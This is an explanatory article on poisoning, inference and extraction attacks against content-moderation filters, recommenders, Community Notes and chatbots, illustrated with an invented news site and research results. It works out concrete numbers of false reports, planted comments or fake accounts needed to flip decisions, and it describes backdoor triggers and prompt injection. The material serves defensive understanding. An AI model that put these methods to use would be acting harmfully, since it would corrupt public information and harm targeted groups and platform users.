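# Poisoning, inference and model-extraction attacks on AI systems that moderate, rank and write public information

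## The systems, the attackers and the three kinds of attack

Poisoning, inference and model extraction are three kinds of attack on machine-learning systems, which are software that derives its behaviour from examples. A poisoning attack corrupts the examples. An inference attack uses the system's answers to find out what the examples contained, and a model-extraction attack uses the answers to rebuild the system. The oldest cases come from computer security. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces poisoning to a 2006 attack on software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms, and to work on spam filters two years later. The same weaknesses now matter for public information because platforms and publishers use machine learning to decide which posts stay up, which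 of them people see, and what a chatbot answers about the news.

### Four systems and where the public touches them

A moderation filter scores each post, and the platform uses the score to decide whether to leave the post alone, demote it, remove it or send it to a human moderator. The public supplies the posts and often the judgements used to train the filter. The textbook chapter *Security and Privacy* describes an image-sharing site where pictures that several users report are added to the training data as violent, while pictures that circulate widely without reports are added as benign. Users of that site have no direct access to the model, but they can test it by uploading a picture and seeing whether it stays up.

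A recommender uses records of what people clicked, watched, rated and followed to produce a ranked list for each person. Their responses to the list become the next round of data. Organised groups have long exploited this loop through review bombing, in which many accounts give a film or product bad ratings for political reasons, as happened to the Amazon series *The Rings of Power* in 2022. According to the chapter, review bombing distorts recommendations as well as ratings unless the operator counters it.

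In a crowd fact-checking system, volunteers write notes on misleading posts and other volunteers rate the notes. The social network X shows a note to everyone once enough contributors with different points of view have rated it helpful. Software decides this by fitting a statistical model to the ratings, so the ratings are its training data and the published note is the output. Contributors can coordinate their ratings. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers that asked its followers to mark a note unhelpful.

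A text generator is a language model that writes answers, summaries or articles. Its training begins with pretraining, a very large run on mostly web text, followed by post-training, a smaller run on selected examples and human judgements that turns the model into an assistant. Many products add retrieval, in which the software fetches web pages when a user asks a question and gives them to the model along with the question. A web page can therefore influence a text generator either by altering the model during training or by being retrieved, in which case it affects only the answers for which it is fetched.

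### What training does

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, called weights. Consider a filter f that reads a comment x and returns the probability that the comment is abusive. Each training example pairs a comment with a label y, "abusive" or "acceptable". A loss function converts the filter's error on an example into a number. Under the common logarithmic loss, an abusive comment that scores 0.9 costs −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, and one that scores 0.2 costs −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. The training program adjusts the weights w in many small steps to make the average loss over all n examples as small as it can:

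L(w) = (1/n) × [loss(f_w(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f_w(xₙ), yₙ)]

For a language model in pretraining, x is a stretch of text and y is the next word or piece of a word. After training, the model answers queries with weights that normally stay fixed until the operator trains it again.

Honest and dishonest labels enter the formula's sum in the same way. Training reduces the loss on the examples in that sum, so a model usually fits them somewhat better than new examples.

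Millgate, an invented regional news site with a comment section and a chatbot, will serve as an example. Its filter scores each comment between 0 and 1 and hides anything above 0.8. Readers can see whether their comment appears, but not its score. Millgate retrains the filter every week. For the training data, it labels a comment "abusive" if three readers report it and "acceptable" if many people read it and nobody reports it. The chatbot runs on a commercial language model that Millgate has post-trained on its own archive and on conversations that readers marked as helpful. For each question, the chatbot also retrieves recent pages from Millgate and the wider web.

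### Three directions of attack

In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data. In the formula, the attacker adds terms to the sum or changes some of the labels, and the training program then trades off errors on honest examples against errors on the attacker's. The attacker may want the model to perform badly overall, to err on a few chosen topics, or to have a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Vassilev and colleagues list real incidents, including those involving Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company withdrew in 2016 after less than a day of hostile conversations on Twitter, and mass mailings meant to retrain Gmail's spam filter. In both, the attackers exploited a model that kept learning from new public input, as Millgate's filter does every week.

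Inference attacks use a model's outputs to learn about its training data. In membership inference, the attacker has a particular record and tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. An unusually low loss or an unusually confident answer on that record is evidence that it was. Other inference attacks estimate an overall property of the training data, such as the share of examples from one demographic group, or recover passages of it word for word.

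In a model-extraction attack, the attacker sends a model many inputs, records the answers, and uses them either to calculate some of the model's weights or to train a surrogate model that gives similar answers. The surrogate serves as a free copy, and attackers can also test disguised inputs or poisoned examples on it, unobserved, before they attack the real system.

| | Millgate's comment filter | Millgate's chatbot |
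|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | A campaign group reports polite comments in favour of a new road until the retrained filter hides such comments | Someone plants text that enters the language model's training data and shifts its answers about a candidate |
| Inference | Someone tests whether a particular deleted comment was a training example | Someone tests whether a reader's private conversation was used in post-training |
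| Extraction | Someone posts test comments, notes which ones appear, and trains a surrogate filter | A competitor collects answers in bulk and trains its own chatbot on them |

Two terms are easy to misread. Engineers also use "inference" to mean running a trained model, so an "inference-time attack" is any attack on a model in use, whatever its purpose. "Training data extraction", the recovery of memorised text, is an inference attack despite its name, because it targets the data, not the model.

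Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, build their survey on the same directions: from data to model, from model to data, and from model to model. They stress that the attacks affect one another. Poisoning can make a model leak more about who or what was in its training data, and a successful extraction can help an attacker recover that data. However, the survey also cites work in which a backdoor made later extraction of the same model less effective.

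### Goals, knowledge and access

Security engineers traditionally classify an attacker's goals by whether they violate confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (the system does what its owner intends) or availability (people can use it). Inference and extraction violate confidentiality, while poisoning usually violates integrity or availability. The campaign against pro-road comments would violate the filter's integrity, because the filter would fail in the way the attacker chose and otherwise work normally. *Security and Privacy* counts a filter as effectively unavailable if it flags almost everything, almost nothing or posts at random, even if its servers are running.

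Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they have full knowledge of the training data and the model's design and settings. In a black-box attack, they can only send queries and see the answers. In a grey-box attack, they know something in between. CyBOK, a reference work on cyber security, calls roughly the same levels perfect, zero and partial knowledge. White-box attackers are rare in practice, but researchers study them because a defence that withstands them should also withstand weaker attackers.

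Millgate's readers are black-box attackers. Contributors to X's Community Notes can see far more of the system, because X publishes both the scoring code and the data behind it. According to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, Meta and TikTok run similar programmes but don't release comparable data on contributors. X's openness lets manipulators study the scoring rule in advance, but it also lets outsiders look for manipulation. The comment's analysis depended on this openness.

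Access to a system is separate from knowledge of it, since someone can influence a system daily without knowing how it works. The three attacks depend on being able to add or alter training data and to send queries, and an ordinary Millgate account allows both. The details of each kind of access also matter. If only Millgate's staff could assign labels, for example, an attacker would have to write comments that did damage under their correct labels. This is called clean-label poisoning, and planting a backdoor this way typically takes more poisoned examples.

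Query access also varies in how much information it gives an attacker. A "hidden" or "visible" label reveals less than an exact score, and a longer answer can reveal more. *When Reasoning Leaks Membership* (2026) reports that when a model displayed its written reasoning, attackers could identify nearly twice the share of training records (the true positive rate) while still wrongly flagging 5% of records that were not in the training data (the false positive rate).

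### How NIST files the three

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues divides AI systems into predictive ones, such as filters, and generative ones, such as chatbots. Within each group, it sorts attacks by the attacker's goal and the capabilities the attack requires. It lists poisoning under both availability and integrity, depending on the attacker's goal. For generative systems, it adds another goal, misuse, which covers attempts to get around an owner's restrictions on a model's output. Poisoning can serve that goal too.

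Membership inference (NISTAML.033) and model extraction (NISTAML.031) both come under "privacy compromise", although extraction need not expose anything about any person. The document explains that researchers in this field have tended to use "privacy" for leaks about a model as well as leaks about its training data, where traditional security taxonomies would say "confidentiality". AISI Japan's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), a catalogue from the Japanese government's AI safety institute, uses "confidentiality" for both but lists model leakage and training-data leakage as different impacts.

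The Japanese wording is the clearer of the two. Membership inference can harm a person whose record was in the data, while extraction harms the owner of the model. The remedies also differ. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what outputs can reveal about a single record, restrains membership inference but offers no guarantee against extraction. Readers who look up the NIST codes will not find model extraction in the index of generative attacks, although the body of the document treats it as a privacy attack on generative systems too.

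### Four neighbouring attacks

News coverage often runs the three attacks together with others that exploit different weaknesses.

In an evasion attack, the attacker disguises a single input. A Millgate reader who respells an insult so that the filter misses it has changed the comment but not the filter. Evasion is common and often crude. In one set of 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 deliberate evasions, which used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images. Evasion can also lead to poisoning in a system that learns from its users. If many people read the respelled insult and nobody reports it, Millgate's rule will add it to the training data as "acceptable". Backdoor attacks combine poisoning and evasion, because the attacker must first plant the trigger during training and later put it into an input.

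A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on in one stream of text. In prompt injection, an attacker hides a command in the material, and the model may carry it out. *Security and Privacy* gives the example of an image containing a command in small print for a moderation model to ignore the rest of the text and answer "no". The attack is called indirect prompt injection when the command is in a web page or document that the software fetches for someone other than the attacker. Neither form changes the model's weights.

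A page that states a falsehood may be enough to manipulate Millgate's chatbot, even without a hidden command, if it ranks well enough for the chatbot to fetch it. AISI Japan calls this "knowledge poisoning" and lists it separately from data poisoning. The attacker tampers with the reference material a model consults and leaves its training data unchanged. The two terms are easy to confuse, but the attacks differ greatly in how quickly they can be fixed. Millgate could stop its chatbot from fetching a false page within minutes, whereas text that has already shaped the weights continues to affect the model until someone retrains or otherwise alters it. Yet a reader who sees the chatbot repeat a false claim often cannot tell from the answer alone whether it came from a retrieved page or the training data.

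Stealing a model's weight files, like extraction, aims to copy the model, and it can yield a perfect copy. The thief gets the files by breaking into a computer or bribing someone who has a password. Both the NIST taxonomy and the Japanese catalogue leave such break-ins to conventional cybersecurity. Firewalls and access controls are the natural protection against intruders, but they do much less against extraction, because the attacker queries the model through the same public service as every other user.

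## Poisoning moderation filters through labels and user reports

Millgate's filter is trained on how readers respond to comments. A comment that receives three reports becomes an "abusive" training example, and one that receives many views and no reports becomes an "acceptable" one. The hard part for an attacker is choosing examples that will make the retrained filter prone to one particular error.

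### One optimisation inside another

Researchers describe poisoning as two nested optimisation problems. The platform solves the inner problem whenever it trains, by looking for the weights that give the lowest average loss on whatever data it has. The attacker faces the outer problem, which is to choose some of that data while anticipating what training will do with it. Write D for the honest examples, P for the planted ones and L for the average loss over both sets together:

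Inner problem (platform): w*(P) = the weights w that minimise L(w) on D and P

Outer problem (attacker): choose P, within the attacker's means, to minimise A(w*(P))

A is the attacker's loss function, which is low when the trained filter makes the error the attacker wants. To keep one abusive comment t visible, the attacker uses A(w) = loss(f_w(t), "acceptable"), the ordinary loss with a false label in place of the true one. An attacker who wants to ruin the whole filter would instead use an A that falls as overall accuracy falls.

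The attacker is limited by how many examples they can plant, whether they can influence labels as well as text, and how odd an example can look before a moderator notices it. These limits matter because the attacker cannot change the weights directly and can only influence the model through the planted examples, P. Solving the outer problem exactly takes a lot of compute, because finding the effect of each candidate P requires training a model on it. Researchers instead test candidates on a surrogate model or estimate their effect from individual training steps.

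### Flipped labels

In label flipping, the attacker attaches the wrong label to an example. The effect is easiest to calculate for a filter that considers only whether a comment contains a certain abusive phrase. Suppose that N training comments contain the phrase and k of them carry the label "abusive". The filter has to give all N the same score p, so its total logarithmic loss on them is

−k ln p − (N − k) ln(1 − p)

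Setting the derivative to zero gives p = k/N, so the score with the lowest loss is the share of those comments labeled "abusive".

At Millgate, 180 of 200 comments with the phrase carry that label. The score is 0.90, so the filter hides new comments with the phrase, although readers can click to open them. A group then posts 400 more abusive comments with the phrase. Its members open them, nobody reports them, and Millgate labels them acceptable. After the next retraining, the score falls to 180/600, or 0.30, which is below Millgate's threshold of 0.8 and would also be below a stricter removal threshold of 0.5.

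The group could have succeeded with far fewer planted comments. The table gives the smallest number that changes the filter's decision, first for this abusive phrase and then for a harmless phrase for which 20 of the 200 original labels are "abusive".

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Comments labelled "acceptable" that get the abusive phrase through | 160 | 25 |
| Comments labelled "abusive" that get the harmless phrase hidden | 161 | 701 |

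A platform that sets a high threshold to protect legitimate speech therefore makes it easier to get abuse through, and a low threshold has the opposite effect. The exact numbers hold only for this simplified filter. A real filter considers the whole comment, so an insult beside the phrase could still raise the score.

Experiments on real text models suggest that a small amount of poisoned data can be enough for an attack to succeed. *A compound data poisoning technique*, a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, combined flipped labels with inserted text and reached a success rate of about 90% after poisoning 0.5% of the training set, which would be 400 comments in a set of 80,000.

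### Harmful examples with correct labels

Clean-label poisoning would remain possible even if Millgate's staff assigned every label. The 400 planted comments might still work if they quoted the phrase to condemn it. Staff would correctly label each one acceptable, and the share of "abusive" labels would fall to 0.30 as before. Together, the comments would misrepresent how people normally use the phrase.

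An attacker who knows more can choose such examples far more precisely. *The perils of stealthy data poisoning attacks in misogynistic content moderation* (Enneifer, Baccini and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack meant to make a filter miss specific misogynistic comments. Earlier attacks of this sort relied on planted trigger phrases, but this one uses only examples already in the training data. It finds them with a concept from TracIn, a method for estimating how much each training example affected a given prediction.

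TracIn uses gradients. The gradient of the loss on an example is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise that loss fastest, and each training step moves the weights the opposite way. For a training example z and a target comment t, the method adds up, over a series of saved training steps,

learning rate × (gradient of the loss on z) · (gradient of the loss on t)

The dot product multiplies the two gradients component by component and sums the results. If the total is positive, training on z also tends to lower the loss on t, which helps the filter classify t correctly. If it is negative, training on z tends to raise the loss on t, and z is an "opponent" of t. For a misogynistic comment that the filter currently catches, the opponents are the training examples that pull its score towards "harmless".

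Enneifer and colleagues added copies or paraphrases of opponents to the training set, which strengthened the influence those examples already had. They measured how often the attack succeeded, how many poisoned examples it needed and how it affected the filter's overall performance. On two datasets, they found that a small fraction of poisoned examples may be enough to make the filter misclassify the target, with almost no change in its performance on other comments. A routine accuracy check would therefore be unlikely to reveal the attack.

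The poison also worked across different models, which matters because an outsider without access to the platform's filter would have to choose the examples with a surrogate. The outsider would still need the platform's training data, or something close to it, to look for opponents, and a public research dataset is easier to get than a company's private records. The attack lets only selected comments through, and the filter still works against the rest.

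Some comments are much harder to attack than others. Xu, Zhang and colleagues criticise the common practice of reporting an average success rate for randomly selected targets, because the average hides this variation (*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, 2025). An attacker who needs one particular comment to stay up can't assume that the average applies to it.

### Backdoors

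In a backdoor attack, the attacker's loss A counts errors only on comments that contain the trigger, and the attacker tries to keep the filter accurate on all other comments. At Millgate, someone might plant abusive comments that all contain the same meaningless string of letters and get them labelled "acceptable". Anyone who knew the string could later add it to an insult to make the insult more likely to be published.

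The k/N formula helps explain why this can take few examples. The abusive phrase already appeared in 200 honest comments, which the planted ones had to outweigh. A string that nobody else uses has no honest examples, so even a small planted set provides all the evidence about it. Its rarity also makes it easy to spot for anyone who searches the data for odd words. However, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists other forms of trigger, including whole sentences and writing styles.

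Searching the training data for a trigger phrase may miss poisoned examples even when the defender knows the phrase. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) describes a way to build poisoned examples that do not contain it. One of its experiments made a German-English translation model turn "iced coffee" into "hot coffee". Stopping training early reduced the effect but also lowered accuracy somewhat.

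### Getting legitimate speech removed

Suppose opponents of Millgate's new road want the filter to hide comments in favour of it. The archive holds 200 such comments, 20 of them labelled "abusive". Planting 701 more, as in the table, would be laborious. Reporting existing comments is much easier, because every flipped label adds an abusive example and removes an acceptable one. If three accounts each report the same 141 polite comments, the share labelled abusive rises to 161 of 200, just above the threshold of 0.8.

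Millgate's labelling rule has a worse weakness. A comment counts as acceptable only if nobody reports it, so a single report removes a polite comment from the training data. If one account reports 176 of the 180 polite comments, 20 abusive examples and 4 acceptable ones remain, an abusive share of 0.83. The filter then hides comments in favour of the road, although no label in its training data is false. The error may persist because few readers open hidden comments, so new "acceptable" labels will arrive slowly.

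In *FABLE*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested a related attack on filters for abusive language. They took harmless posts connected with one demographic group, inserted a trigger word and changed the labels to "abusive". The attack targeted Black people in a dataset of 16,672 comments from the Civil Comments platform, and women in a dataset of 6,883 tweets labelled for sexism. The researchers trained three filters on the poisoned data, all based on BERT, a small language model by present standards, or on a variant of it. They compared accuracy and the gap between groups in how often each filter flagged a post.

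With a standard BERT filter, accuracy on the tweets fell from 89.0% to 83.8%, and the gap grew from 6.6 to 8.3 percentage points. On both datasets, the gap widened most in a filter trained with a step to reduce bias. This filter's gap rose from 1.1 to 10.3 points on the Civil Comments data. Liang and colleagues also found that the opposite label change for the comparison group, from "abusive" to "harmless", widened the gap almost as much. An attacker can thus disadvantage one group by making the filter more lenient towards another.

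These results assume a powerful attacker who knows the filter's design and has its training data. Liang and colleagues give the example of a spy whom a rival platform has sent to work inside the company. Such access is plausible, and INSS (2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, treats insiders and crowdsourced labelling as a distinct point of attack. The study's poisoning rates are also high, from 10% to 100%, though they are shares of the targeted group's harmless posts, not of the whole training set. The two fairness measures are indirect, since they record the size of a gap but not its direction, and neither isolates the harmless posts that a filter wrongly flags.

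People can file false reports without insider access, and organised groups already do. Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms*, describe how activists used Instagram's reporting tools to close porn performers' accounts and how political groups got rivals' content removed from Facebook. In those cases the reports led directly to removals. Such reports poison a moderation filter only if the platform also trains it on the reports or the resulting removals.

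The same researchers held design workshops with 18 people, including online moderators, in 2021 and 2022. One moderator wanted communities to be able to tell a model which of its flags were wrong, but expected hostile groups to use the same channel to feed it bad data. Warner and colleagues suggest training a separate model for each community so that bad feedback from one would not affect the others, but a racist forum could then train its own model to accept racism.

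### What has happened on real platforms

The most direct account from a company is *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), which draws on Bursztein's anti-abuse work at Google. He wrote that advanced spammers regularly reported large quantities of spam to Gmail as "not spam". Google saw at least four large-scale attempts of this kind between late November 2017 and early 2018. This tactic, which Bursztein calls "model skewing", is label flipping through a feedback button.

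Bursztein separately describes "feedback weaponization", in which attackers use reports or ratings against legitimate content. His examples are a black-market post about using Google to take out a competitor and a campaign of one-star ratings against CNN's app. He warns designers to expect any feedback mechanism to be abused this way. He does not say whether the four attempts changed Gmail's filter. Even if they shifted one classifier, they may have had little effect on users, because Gmail combined several classifiers with a reputation system.

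In 2016, after Google announced machine-learning software for detecting abusive comments, users of the forum 4chan began "Operation Google", a public attempt to sabotage the tool. They replaced racial slurs with the names of technology companies, including Google. This was evasion at first, because it hid slurs behind innocent words. It could have become poisoning if human labellers had recognised the code and marked the comments as abusive, because a filter retrained on those labels might have begun to flag the company's name.

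*Evolving Hate Speech Online* (Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini, 2025) describes the campaign's aim but reports no measured effect. A large effect on the word "Google" would have been difficult to achieve because the word appears in so many ordinary comments that N in the formula is very large. Participants would have needed a vast number of abusive examples to move the share, many more than for a rarer word.

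Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users provoked into posting abuse, is the most famous case, although it was a text generator and not a filter. The episode is weaker evidence of poisoning than its reputation suggests, because users could also get Tay to repeat text on command. An offensive post therefore does not by itself prove that the model had changed.

All of these episodes are years old, and none comes with measurements of a moderation filter before and after an attack. To make that comparison, outsiders would need the filter's training data, labelling rules and past versions, which platforms rarely publish. Without them, it is hard to tell a poisoned filter from a badly trained one. The experiments show that the attacks can work on research datasets, and Google's account shows that people attempt them at scale. People outside the companies largely don't know how often the attacks succeed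 against deployed filters.

### False feedback after a decision

Some platforms now use language models for moderation and let a human reviewer comment on the model's judgement before it becomes final. Dishonest comments can reverse a correct judgement without retraining the model. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented reviewer comments on two collections of hateful and harmless posts. Some comments excused hateful posts as jokes or quotations, and others alleged hidden prejudice in harmless ones.

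Both kinds of false feedback worked, but their effect varied greatly between models. On one collection, the most damaging comments reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 from 83.9% to 63.4% and that of Google's Gemini 2.5 from 84.8% to 43.7%. Both companies have since released newer models, but the results show that models with similar initial accuracy can differ widely in how well they resist false feedback. Most of the models were more easily misled about harmless posts than harmful ones, so wrongful removal was the more likely error. Telling the models to reassess the post independently recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

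The attack in the experiment changes a decision without changing the model's weights, so it is relevant to poisoning only if the platform later uses the overturned decisions as training labels. One dishonest reviewer could then cause an immediate error and add a flipped label to the training data for the next version of the filter. If the platform stored the model's original judgement and the reviewer's identity with each label, it could later find and remove that reviewer's labels. This would be much harder if it had kept only the final verdict.

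## Poisoning recommendation and crowd fact-checking systems

A moderation filter can learn from a reported comment without any record of who reported it, but a recommender needs such records because it learns about each account as well as each item. An attacker can therefore give an account a history that makes its later clicks or ratings count where the attacker wants them to. Community Notes has a similar weakness because it scores its volunteers' ratings with a formula adapted from recommenders.

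### Positions learned from past behaviour

Suppose Millgate adds a list of recommended articles to its site. Its data form a large table with a row for each reader, a column for each article and a 1 wherever a reader clicked. Most cells are empty, and the recommender has to predict what would go in them. Matrix factorisation does this by giving every reader and every article a short list of numbers, which work like coordinates on a map. The predicted interest of reader u in article v is the dot product of the two positions:

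score = p_u · q_v

Training finds the positions that minimise the sum of the squared errors on the known cells plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared coordinates. This penalty, a form of regularisation, keeps a position close to zero until there is enough data to move it.

Nobody assigns meanings to the coordinates in advance. If there are two, the first might come to reflect an interest in politics and the second an interest in sport. An article at (0.8, 0) would then score 0.8 for a politics reader at (1, 0) and 0 for a sports fan at (0, 1).

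An account's click history determines its position. If a reader has clicked n sports articles, all at (0, 1), the best-fitting position is (0, n/(n + λ)). With λ = 1, the account's sports coordinate is 0.5 after one click and 0.9 after nine. A new account starts near zero, and its owner can move it by choosing what to click. These positions can also reveal things about real readers, but an attacker who wants to change the recommendations only has to influence the positions.

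### How fake profiles raise an item's exposure

An article's position depends in turn on who clicked it. Suppose four politics readers at (1, 0) have clicked an article in favour of Millgate's new road. With λ = 1, the article sits at (0.8, 0), and its score for sports fans is 0. A campaigner now creates four accounts, gives them long sports histories that place them close to (0, 1), and clicks the road article from each. The article moves to about (0.8, 0.8), and its score for every genuine sports fan rises from 0 to about 0.8.

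Four accounts are enough here because the recommender had no other evidence about sports fans and this article. If it had recorded that forty other sports fans saw the article and ignored it, the second coordinate would be 4/45, or about 0.09. Planted comments also have less effect on a moderation filter when it has other evidence to learn from.

Researchers call this a shilling attack, and it can bury an item as well as promote one. Its success depends largely on what else the fake accounts click. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared ways of filling the fake profiles on MovieLens-1M, a public dataset of film ratings from about 6,000 people. They added fake users equal to 1% of the real ones and tried to promote five films. Before the attack, at least one of the five appeared in the top 20 recommendations for 6.1% of users. Filling the profiles with random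 films raised this only to 6.2%. Using an existing method that chose the films by testing them on a surrogate model raised it to 7.4%.

That result assumes the platform's recommender is the same type as the surrogate. In a related test of the same method, exposure in the top ten rose by 32% on a matching recommender but by 16% to 22% on three others. Xie and colleagues narrowed the gap by optimising the profiles against slightly altered versions of the surrogate. On one recommender of a different type, top-20 exposure was 2.9% without an attack, 3.3% with the original method and 4.3% with their refinement.

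### Attacks with very few accounts

Sceptics doubt that anyone could create and run accounts equal to 1% of a platform's users unnoticed, which would mean 10,000 accounts on a platform with a million users. In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out to show that 0.05%, or 500 accounts, can have an effect.

Their method promotes an unappealing item by pairing it with an appealing one. The attacker uses a surrogate model to find a "trigger item" that would be easy to recommend to the target audience. The fake profiles promote the trigger item and also contain the unappealing one. Since recommenders rely heavily on which items people choose together, the unappealing item benefits from the trigger item's popularity. The term "trigger" comes from backdoor attacks, but here the trigger links two items in the training data, and nobody has to enter it later to activate the attack.

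Mao and colleagues used four public datasets: Amazon books, Amazon art supplies, Steam games and MovieLens-1M. They attacked the matrix-factorisation recommender WRMF and two neural networks, ItemAE and Mult-VAE. They generated the fake profiles with WRMF, using half of each dataset. The table gives the share of target users who had the promoted item in their top 20 when the attack was on WRMF itself and the poisoning ratio was 0.05%.

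| Dataset | Fake accounts | No attack | Earlier attack | IndirectAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Books | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0.38% |
| Amazon Arts | 4 | 0.013% | 0.013% | 0.029% |
| Steam | 7 | 0% | 0% | 0.83% |
| MovieLens-1M | 1 | 5.82% | 5.36% | 6.20% |

The profiles also worked on the two neural networks, despite their different design. At a ratio of 0.1%, or ten fake accounts, exposure on Amazon Books reached 1.14% with WRMF and 0.76% with each neural network.

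These effects are tiny in absolute terms. The main Amazon Books results are all multiples of about 0.095%, which suggests a test group of roughly 1,050 people, and 0.38% of that group would be four people. The MovieLens result is weaker still. The earlier attack, which was also meant to promote the item, coincided with a fall of almost half a percentage point, so a rise of similar size after IndirectAD could easily be chance. IndirectAD also did best on groups of users with similar tastes. When the researchers chose the target users of Amazon Books at random, five fake accounts achieved an exposure of only 0.01% with WRMF.

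The researchers tested whether a platform could spot the fake profiles. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random fake profile as more suspicious than a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An existing detector scored at most 0.22. They present this as a failure to detect the attack, but a defender who reversed the detector's ranking would score at least 0.78. A simple check for unusual pairs of items scored 0.72 at the higher poisoning ratio. When only 30% of the fake profiles contained both items, the score fell to 0.61, but exposure also fell, from 0.74% to 0.40%.

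Mao and colleagues left bot detection, fraud detection and the cost of opening accounts out of their tests, and assumed that the attacker had data from the same platform or a closely related one. They do not claim that the attack would get past a large platform's defences, but they cite earlier work in which other researchers attacked live services, including YouTube, Amazon and Yelp, with fake clicks or visits. IndirectAD adds evidence that the number of accounts needed is a weaker barrier than the usual 1% figure suggests, at least for small gains within a like-minded group.

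### How Community Notes scores a note

An attacker poisons a recommender with fake accounts that imitate the people whose recommendations the attacker wants to change, but fake accounts in Community Notes have to imitate people who disagree with one another.

Until March 2022 the programme decided by majority whether a note was helpful, as Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) describe in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*. Under that rule, whoever controlled the most accounts could win. X, then called Twitter, replaced it with a "bridging" algorithm that looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. The algorithm predicts the rating that user u gives to note n, where 1 means helpful, 0.5 somewhat helpful and 0 not helpful:

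predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

The first term, μ, is the general level of ratings, and i_u is the user's tendency to rate generously or harshly. The last term is matrix factorisation with one coordinate each for the user and the note. It captures support for a note from people who share its point of view. The remaining term, i_n, measures the note's helpfulness after accounting for the others. X publishes a note when i_n exceeds about 0.40.

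The effect appears in a simple case with μ = 0.3, i_u = 0, no regularisation, and equal numbers of raters at f = +0.5 and f = −0.5. Once 0.3 is subtracted from every rating, training amounts to drawing a straight line through the average rating on each side. The line's slope is f_n, and its height at f = 0 is i_n.

| Ratings at +0.5 | Ratings at −0.5 | i_n | f_n |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 | All 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
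| All 1 | All 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| All 1 | Six in ten are 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The note with one-sided support scores 0.2 and stays hidden, while the note that both sides like scores 0.7. Extra supporters at +0.5 cannot raise the first note's score, because the average on that side is already 1. But if six in ten ratings on the hostile side become 1, its score rises to 0.5 and X publishes it.

An attacker can raise a note's score without persuading anyone on the hostile side. With ten honest raters on each side, seven planted accounts at −0.5 that rate the note 1 would lift i_n to 0.41. X's basic rule also requires f_n to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, which would raise the number of planted accounts needed to eleven. Getting a note taken down is simpler, because the attacker only has to break the agreement between the two sides. If all twenty honest raters like a note, ten planted accounts at −0.5 that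 rate it 0 push f_n to 0.5, and the note no longer qualifies.

Accounts with little history are also useful to an attacker. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that regularisation keeps a new rater's f_u near zero, so the model treats the newcomer as politically neutral. In the example, fourteen neutral accounts would lift the one-sided note's i_n above 0.40. An attacker would need only half as many accounts with an established history on the hostile side, and so might build such histories first.

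### Faking agreement

In *Gaming Consensus* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Selvam, Baxter and colleagues tested this kind of attack on X's own data. Their hypothetical attacker controls several accounts and first uses them to rate ordinary notes in patterns that place the accounts at different points along the scale. All the accounts then rate the target note helpful, which the algorithm counts as agreement across the divide. The attacker can estimate the accounts' positions from X's public code and the ratings X publishes after 48 hours.

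The researchers tested the two stages separately. For the first, they simulated 100 accounts that each rated 100 existing notes. A small model predicted from a note's text how the algorithm would score it, and each account rated the notes as someone at its intended position would. The intended positions ranged from −0.5 to +0.5, and the accounts ended up spread between −0.4 and +0.4.

For the second stage, they took real notes less than two weeks old, since X fixes a note's status after two weeks. They added the most effective rating to each note, recalculated its score and repeated this until the score passed 0.40. The table shows how many notes needed fewer than ten added ratings.

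| Notes with a starting score below | Accounts between −0.4 and +0.4 | Accounts between −1 and +1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (X's "not helpful" threshold) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (publication threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure, that up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes could be manipulated, comes from the wider range. That range includes positions that real users occupy but the simulated accounts did not reach, so 7.0% is the better estimate of what the demonstrated attack could do. Both figures cover notes with low scores, which need not be false or badly written. An accurate note on a divisive subject can score below 0.24 because one side rejects it. Notes that most people on all sides considered unhelpful were safe from manipulation.

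Selvam and colleagues also found that a "not helpful" vote can raise a note's score, again because the model fits a straight line to the ratings. Suppose five raters are at −0.4 and five at −0.6, and three in each group rate a note 1 while the others rate it 0. With μ = 0.3 and no regularisation, the line is flat and i_n is 0.3. If someone at −1 then rates the note 0, the line tilts to fit this low point and rises towards the other side of the scale, where nobody has voted. This raises i_n, which is measured at the centre, from 0.3 to 0.7. Regularisation makes the increase smaller in practice, and the effect occurs only when the existing raters are tightly bunched on one side and the new rater is more extreme in the same direction. Still, the score can depend on an extrapolation about people who have not rated the note.

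The paper estimates the cost of an attack on one note as

C = c_m + n_v × n_a × c_a + n_v × c_v

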